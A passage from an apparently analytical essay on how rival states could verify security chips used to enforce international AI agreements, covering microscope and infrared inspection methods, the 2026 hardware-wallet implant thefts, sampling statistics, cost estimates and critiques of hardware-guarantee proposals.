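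An attacker who had a chance to read the genuine chip's pattern could defeat this method by storing a copy in a substitute chip. Circuits that respond differently to each of many inputs make this harder, though researchers have learned to predict the responses of some designs. The method also cannot show whether the chip was sound in the first place. If someone swapped it before its pattern was recorded, the inspectors will later accept the substitute as genuine.

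A photograph of the back of the die can serve as a second identifier that doesn't rely on the chip's own electronics. Grinding leaves fine ridges that interfere with infrared inspection but probably differ enough between dies to tell them apart. A mirror polish would remove the ridges, so the inspectors might have to mark a polished die in some other way.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers it easy to check that nobody has tampered with chips in a data centre, if they were good tamper-evident chips to begin with. Verifiers would still need to check that the chips were made correctly at the factory and weren't altered in transit.

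### Implants in cryptocurrency wallets

In October 2026, thieves emptied the accounts of people who had bought Ledger hardware wallets from CryptoBilis, an authorised reseller in Malaysia. Zetter (2026), in *Who Is Planting Backdoors in Ledger Crypto Wallets?*, reports that they took about $102 million in cryptocurrency from some 315 accounts. Zorz (2026), in *Hidden implant in Ledger hardware wallets linked to $93M theft*, reports that an implant was found in one of the affected devices.

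Ledger and its competitor Trezor had told customers for years to buy only from them or from authorised resellers. Joe Grand, a hardware hacker, had found simpler implants in several Ledger wallets from unauthorised sellers and warned the company in March. By October the attackers had moved to resellers that customers trusted. A man in Germany found implants in two wallets he had bought at different branches of a large electronics chain.

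Ledger and the German buyer disagreed about where the tampering took place. Ledger suggested that resellers had bought stock from illegitimate sources or resold returned devices. The buyer suspected Ledger's own supply chain, because a shop employee had told him that the devices were new and that returns went back to Ledger. Nobody can estimate the share of affected wallets from such reports, since owners who opened a clean wallet had little reason to report it. A random sample of wallets from each reseller would provide an estimate.

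Trezor's devices were affected too. The company said on 13 October that it had no evidence of compromised devices, but Grand had reported implants in two of them in August, according to *Trezor Wallets Also Compromised with Implants* (Zetter, 2026). By early November, Trezor was warning customers itself (Markovic, 2026, *Trezor warns some of its wallets may hide a seed-stealing implant*). A software update neutralises the implants but can't protect recovery phrases (the lists of words that give access to an account) that thieves already have, according to *Trezor Identifies Implants in Three Safe 5 Devices* (EconoTimes, 2026). At the end of November, Ledger was still investigating cases in Germany and the United Arab Emirates.

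These implants were extra parts inside the device, not changes to its security chip, so dissecting chips would not have revealed them, however many were sampled. Recognising the chip by its electrical pattern would not have helped either if the original chip was still in place. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *Ledger Confirms Hardware Wallet Tampering Amid $86M Crypto Theft Reports* that the implants could also bypass the wallets' own authenticity checks. Buyers and researchers found them by opening the case and looking. Treaty inspectors would also need to open finished devices, chosen at random from those in use, and compare the circuit boards with reference photographs.

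## What does each method cost, and what would two distrustful states need?

When chips are made on a mature process, the main expenses in checking them are microscope time and specialists. The chips themselves cost very little. A 200-millimetre wafer, a common size for 130-nanometre production, holds more than 2,500 chips of 10 mm² and costs perhaps one or two thousand dollars, so a laboratory can destroy a hundred chips for less than an afternoon on an electron microscope costs.

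The table compares the methods for a 10 mm² security chip made at 130 nanometres.

| Method | Claim tested | Attacker it can expose | Main blind spot | Time per chip | Equipment | Skill | Chips destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the layout, equivalence check | Source to layout | Someone who corrupted the file before auditors adopted it | Everything after the file | Hours to days, once per design | Computers | Chip designers | None |
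| Full delayering | Layout to mask, mask to chip | File tamperer, insider or factory that changed cells or wiring | Doping | About 3 weeks | Etching and polishing tools, electron microscope | Specialist laboratory | Each one examined, plus 50–100 for practice |
| Backside electron microscopy | Layout to mask, mask to chip | The same attackers, if they changed cells | Wiring, look-alike cells | About 1 week | Milling machine, electron microscope | Specialist laboratory | Each one examined |
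| Infrared imaging | Mask to chip | Someone who swapped the chip or added a large block | Wiring, doping, small changes | Under 1 hour | Modified camera, motorised stage | Trained technician | None |
| X-ray imaging | Layout to mask, mask to chip | Anyone who changed cells or wiring | Doping | About 4½ years at 2024 speeds | Synchrotron | Research physicists | Probably each one examined |
| Scan test | All three | Someone who cut a wire or exchanged a gate | Logic that detects the test | Seconds | Chip tester | Test engineer | None |
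| Power and timing fingerprint | Mask to chip | Someone who substituted some of the chips | Small Trojans | Minutes | Oscilloscope, probes | Signal analyst | None |
| Laser logic state imaging | Mask to chip | Someone who added dormant gates | Many wiring changes | About 6 days | Laser scanning microscope | Failure analyst | None |

The electron microscope times assume the speed that Puschner and colleagues reached on their 90-nanometre chip, about 16 hours per square millimetre. At that speed, imaging the cells takes 163 hours. Full delayering takes roughly three times as long if the two lowest metal layers need equally detailed images and the wider wires above add little time. The X-ray time is for 20-nanometre detail, and the planned upgrade to the X-ray source would cut it to about six weeks.

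Every method in the table that leaves the chip usable either shows little of its wiring or depends on how the chip behaves.

### Prices

Public prices are scarce, and the best one is for the cheapest equipment. *Open-IRIS* (Becker, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes an automated infrared rig built for less than $1,000. Its resolution was 3.47 micrometres with a 20× lens. The rows of cells in SkyWater's 130-nanometre library are about 2.7 micrometres tall, so this rig could show memory blocks but not separate one gate from the next. Its stage was accurate to only 35.5 micrometres, so software has to align the images by their content.

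Huang's machine has the same positioning problem. Ordinary panorama software fails on the repetitive patterns of a chip, so Huang wrote a stitching program. An operator spends a few minutes approving the alignment along the top and left edges, where an error would spread across the whole picture, and the program aligns the rest. The blog page containing *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* also shows pictures from a commercial laser microscope. They are clearer than those from a home-built rig, but Huang describes the microscope only as "very expensive".

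The other prices here are rough estimates from typical charges, not quotations:

- **Electron microscope:** A university might charge an outside user $100 an hour. Imaging the cells of one chip would cost about $16,000, and imaging every layer about $50,000, before salaries.
- **Commercial analysis:** Dissecting and reconstructing a whole chip takes weeks of microscope time and months of skilled work, so a laboratory would probably charge hundreds of thousands of dollars.
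- **Synchrotron:** At $500 an hour, one chip would cost about $20 million at the 2024 speed and $500,000 after the upgrade.
- **Production:** A set of masks for a 130-nanometre process might cost $100,000 to $300,000, and a small batch of wafers a few tens of thousands more.

### What proposals for AI agreements assume

Early work on verifying AI agreements mostly set chip inspection aside. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* treats a full defence against supply-chain attacks as beyond its scope and recommends open-source security hardware as a useful step. Later proposals call for inspection, but usually in only a few sentences.

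*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a "guarantee processor", ideally an open-source chip, that sits between an AI chip and the outside world and checks what the AI chip does. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both chips and wipes their secret keys if anyone breaks in. All parties must be satisfied with the security of the supply chain. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which concerns the same device, suggests looking for backdoors by comparing the open design with physical scans of randomly selected chips.

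Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, go into more detail. They suggest extensive tests on about one finished device in a thousand. If p is the share of devices tested and n is the number of compromised ones, the chance that the sample includes at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this gives the 63% they quote. (Their footnote mislabels the formula as the chance that the sample includes no compromised devices.) The chance of including at least one falls to about 10% if 100 devices are compromised and 1% if ten are.

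The 63% figure also depends on the tests recognising every compromised device in the sample. Aarne and Petrie would image only some of the sampled chips in detail, to save money. If they imaged one in ten this way, and only detailed imaging could reveal the backdoor, the chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices would drop from 63% to just under 10%. They also note that stealing a powerful AI model may require compromising only one device, which sampling at this rate would almost never find.

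Aarne and Petrie propose several safeguards in addition to sampling. Inspectors from each bloc would watch the factory, a party other than the manufacturer would test every chip, and chips would be assigned at random to laboratories and customers. They conclude that defeating all these safeguards "appears extremely difficult to achieve, even for a small number of chips". That is plausible for an outsider or a lone employee, but less convincing for a government that controls the factory, because it could defeat several of the safeguards together. They also propose locking the manufacturing equipment so that it produces only the approved design. But a lithography machine prints whatever mask it holds, so the lock would have to recognise the right masks, and somebody would have to check those masks first.

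Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more cautious. They recommend monitoring AI chips with separate devices, partly because these can have simpler designs and better supply chains. Each side would oversee the manufacture of the devices, scan them and take apart a random sample. They rate delayering, scanning and circuit verification as challenging or ambitious. They warn that securing the hardware and software together may be "slow, technically challenging, and expensive", and they list matching a scanned layout to its source code as an open research problem.

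To save time, they suggest delayering several copies of a chip to different depths and scanning all the layers at once. This works for detecting a mask-level change, which is in every copy. It is much weaker against substitution, because the laboratory would examine only one layer of each chip in the sample.

They also suggest scanning only the security module of a large chip. But they point out that the module could be a decoy with no real connection to the rest of the chip. Inspectors would have to trace its wiring outwards, possibly across much of the die. A separate security chip would be easier to examine completely, although inspectors would still need to trace its connections on the circuit board.

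Other proposals are optimistic about visiting factories, which is easier than dissecting chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the inspection and continuous monitoring of factories as highly feasible within a year. It also calls for inspectors to confirm that a few randomly selected chips implement the intended design. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes on-site inspection as deployable now, but it cites an auditing framework whose highest assurance levels, which include destructive tests of sample hardware, are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) assesses technical feasibility and leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, which may determine whether anyone gets to see a chip's layout file.

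### Two processors instead of one

States could also reduce their reliance on inspection. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc design and make its own guarantee processor, with every output passing through both. If the outputs differ, the device locks. Each side then has to trust only its own processor. As an illustration, Aarne and Petrie have overhead rising from 5% to 10%.

This is attractive because it would work even against changes no microscope can see. But both sides still have to trust the circuit that compares the outputs and the enclosure around it. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting enclosures from different blocs. A backdoor could also leak a key without changing any output.

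Sabotage would also be easier. A processor made to give wrong answers could lock a rival's AI chips, a risk that *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* acknowledges. It mentions using three processors and following the majority, but two rival blocs would have to find a third manufacturer that both trusted. It also suggests running the checks on FPGAs, whose uniform structure might make physical changes easier to spot.

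### A programme for 1,000 chips

Suppose two states order 1,000 of the 10 mm² chips from a factory in one of their countries, and the factory uses an open 130-nanometre process kit.

Before production, each side rebuilds the layout from the source code on its own computers and compares hashes with the other. Both sides also run an equivalence check, confirm that the layout contains no look-alike cells, and agree on the metal fill. According to Baker and colleagues, a modern commercial design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores, but a chip this simple needs far fewer. These checks should expose anyone who corrupted the file before the two sides adopted it. They would not catch a backdoor in the source code that both sides' auditors missed.

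When the chips are ready, both sides examine all 1,000 before anyone knows which ones the laboratories will receive. Each side runs scan tests with its own secret patterns, measures power consumption, records the start-up pattern of some memory cells and photographs each chip through its back. If photographing one chip takes about 100 pictures and half an hour, photographing all 1,000 takes 500 hours with one machine, or 100 hours with five.

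This stage should reveal whether a warehouse thief swapped in a different chip, or an attacker cut a wire or added a block of memory. bunniestudios' *Name that Ware, January 2023* (2023) points out that it is hard even to tell from outside the package whether someone has replaced a chip with an inferior clone. A picture of the back would probably also show whether someone had resynthesised the logic, because the cells would be in different places. A few extra gates that recognise a scan test could still go undetected. Huang thinks infrared pictures leave too little room to hide them at 130 nanometres, but nobody has measured how often that is true.

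Each side then draws 105 chips at random, up to 100 for finding a delayering recipe and five as evidence. That leaves 790 chips for use. With five chips, even a laboratory that misses half of the altered chips is very likely to find a mask-level change in the cells or wiring. This should catch changes made by the file tamperer, the factory insider, or a malicious factory that altered every chip, unless the change is one the laboratory can never see, such as altered doping.

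Dissecting ten chips reveals much less about substitution. If the factory had mixed in 50 chips made from a second set of masks, the two samples together would include at least one of them only about 40% of the time. For 95% confidence, the laboratories would need to examine 57 chips. Photographing just the cells from behind would take about 9,300 microscope hours and cost $930,000. If ten altered chips were enough to matter, the laboratories would need to examine 258 chips, which would take 42,000 hours and cost $4.2 million. Ten microscopes could do this larger job in about six months. Two governments could afford that, but they would have to order more chips to replace those they destroyed.

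Finally, the two sides disable the scan chains, load the keys and assign the surviving chips to sites at random. Inspectors later open some of the finished devices and check the chips' start-up patterns against the records, which makes it risky to swap chips after the inspection.

Some attacks would still get past the whole programme, such as a backdoor that was in the design from the start, a doping change in every chip, or a few altered cells in a handful of substituted chips.

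Here is a rough budget for the version with ten full dissections:

| Item | Estimated cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Masks and wafers | $300,000 | Typical 130-nanometre prices |
| Electron microscopes | $500,000 | 5,000 hours at $100 |
| Infrared machines and testers | $100,000 | Better optics than Becker's rig |
| Staff | $2,000,000 | Ten specialists for a year |
| **Total** | **$2,900,000** | About $3,700 per surviving chip |

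That is about an eighth of the $30,000 that Baker and colleagues cite for one NVIDIA H100 AI processor. It is also in the same range as funding for the whole field. They report $4.1 million of grants in 2024 for research on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, and an expected $2–10 million announced in 2025 for hardware mechanisms more broadly.

Larger lots would be much cheaper per chip. Ten dissections check for mask-level changes as well in a lot of 100,000 chips as in one of 1,000, so the same $2.9 million would come to $29 a chip, plus the extra wafers, photography and testing.

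### Dust, forgery and unequal laboratories

The first disputes would probably be about dirt. A chip of this size might contain a million cells, counting fillers. At the false-alarm rate for exchanged gates on Puschner and colleagues' 90-nanometre chip, about one cell in 3,300, each chip would produce some 300 alarms. The laboratory can compare the same cells on a second chip. The expected number that would raise a false alarm on both chips by chance is:

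1,000,000 × (1/3,300)² ≈ 0.09

An alarm that repeats on two chips is therefore probably not caused by dust. It might still have a harmless cause, such as software that handles a rare type of cell badly, but it deserves a joint examination. An alarm on only one chip is harder to dismiss, because that chip could be a substitute. Someone has to examine the picture and, if dirt hides the cell, clean the spot and photograph it again.

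A state might also invent a mismatch to delay a rival or justify leaving the agreement. If it alleges a mask-level change, the other side can test the claim. The accuser names the location, and the two sides draw a fresh chip and examine that spot together. Preparing the chip may take a day or more, but photographing an area 100 micrometres on a side takes about ten minutes.

An alleged substitution is harder to resolve because the accuser has already taken the only evidence apart. The earlier records help, since a planted fake would have to match the recorded start-up pattern and infrared picture. But a laboratory can use an ion beam to cut and join wires on a genuine chip, so the records can't rule out forged evidence. The observers therefore have to be present from the moment someone unseals the chip, and both sides should receive a hash of each picture as soon as the microscope produces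 it.

Some findings will still be ambiguous. Baker and colleagues suggest responding in stages. The inspecting side could first ask for clarification, then carry out a focused investigation or demand more intrusive checks. If those failed, it could demand a temporary pause of computing clusters or impose partial penalties. A graduated response suits chip inspection because a single alarm is weak evidence, and it takes repeated alarms to make a strong case. It also prevents a false accusation from immediately shutting down a data centre.

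If one state has much better microscopes, the other may doubt findings that it can't reproduce. It may also worry that its rival knows exactly which changes the weaker laboratory will miss. The two sides could measure the gap cheaply by setting each other the blind test that Puschner and colleagues used, with changes planted in copies of the layout file. A side that scored badly could send staff to work at the better laboratory or ask a third country for help. Baker and colleagues note that states may trust a third party's good faith more easily, but that third parties may take longer to set up and lack the intelligence capabilities of major states.

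### Factory secrets

The two sides can exchange layouts and pictures freely if the process kit is open, but if it is confidential, the factory's government may refuse because the pictures reveal how the factory builds its cells. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a small group of experts from each country do the work under strong information security. Baker and colleagues add that disclosure may do less harm than it seems to, because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the design information for leading AI chips, though this is unlikely to reassure a company that still has secrets to protect.

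With a small group, each government also has to rely on the word of a few people. Letting the experts take the pictures home for their own analysis would help, but a factory would resist this.

Researchers disagree about how much of the inspection procedure should be public. Aarne and Petrie want to publish it, since the most likely attackers are the participating states, which will know it anyway. Baker and colleagues think it may be best to keep some details secret, so that a cheater has to worry about unknown checks. For chips, the states could publish everything except the test patterns and the choice of samples, keeping those secret until each is needed.

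### Older or newer process?

An older process makes nearly everything in the programme easier. The design kits are open, inspectors can tell individual gates apart in infrared images, and the electron microscope works faster. Puschner and colleagues needed more than twice as long to image each square millimetre of their 28-nanometre chip as of their 90-nanometre chip.

A newer process fits far more circuitry into the same area. Huang's 22-nanometre Baochip-1x has a 350-megahertz processor, 2 megabytes of SRAM and 4 megabytes of permanent storage, according to Posch (2026), in Hackaday's *Baochip-1x*. At 130 nanometres, one SRAM cell takes up roughly 2.4 square micrometres, so 2 megabytes would cover about 40 square millimetres before any supporting circuitry, which is four times the area of the whole chip in the programme above.

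Speed may be a more serious obstacle. Baker and colleagues estimate that a device monitoring the traffic between AI servers would have to handle about 100 gigabytes per second, so a chip running at 100 megahertz would need to process 1,000 bytes every clock cycle. A 130-nanometre chip would be far too slow to recheck the work of even one of the 192 computing units in NVIDIA's Blackwell processor, an ability that *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes as desirable for the guarantee processor.

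Vitalik Buterin, whose essay called for published chip layouts, expects that secure hardware may be ten or more times less efficient. This hardly matters for a chip that only stores keys and signs approvals. If it used 1 watt instead of 0.1, the extra power would be less than a thousandth of the roughly 1,300 watts that a data centre needs for each H100, going by the figures in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. But almost no government or company would accept a tenfold loss of efficiency in the AI processors themselves.

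As a compromise, the two states could divide the work between old and new chips. A chip made with an older process, which both sides can inspect thoroughly, would hold the keys and give the final approval, while faster chips monitored the data. Because the old chip can't detect false reports from a single fast chip, the states could use a fast chip from each bloc and have the old chip compare short summaries of their results. Inspectors would then concentrate on the old chip, which is small enough to check.

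Buterin also expects inspection to remain work for specialists. Huang is more hopeful about amateurs and has published a video on turning a USB microscope into an infrared camera. An amateur with that equipment can count the memory blocks on a suitable chip, but finding a single swapped gate takes an electron microscope and people who know how to prepare the chip. The need for specialists is a bigger problem for someone buying a hardware wallet than for a state, which can employ its own.
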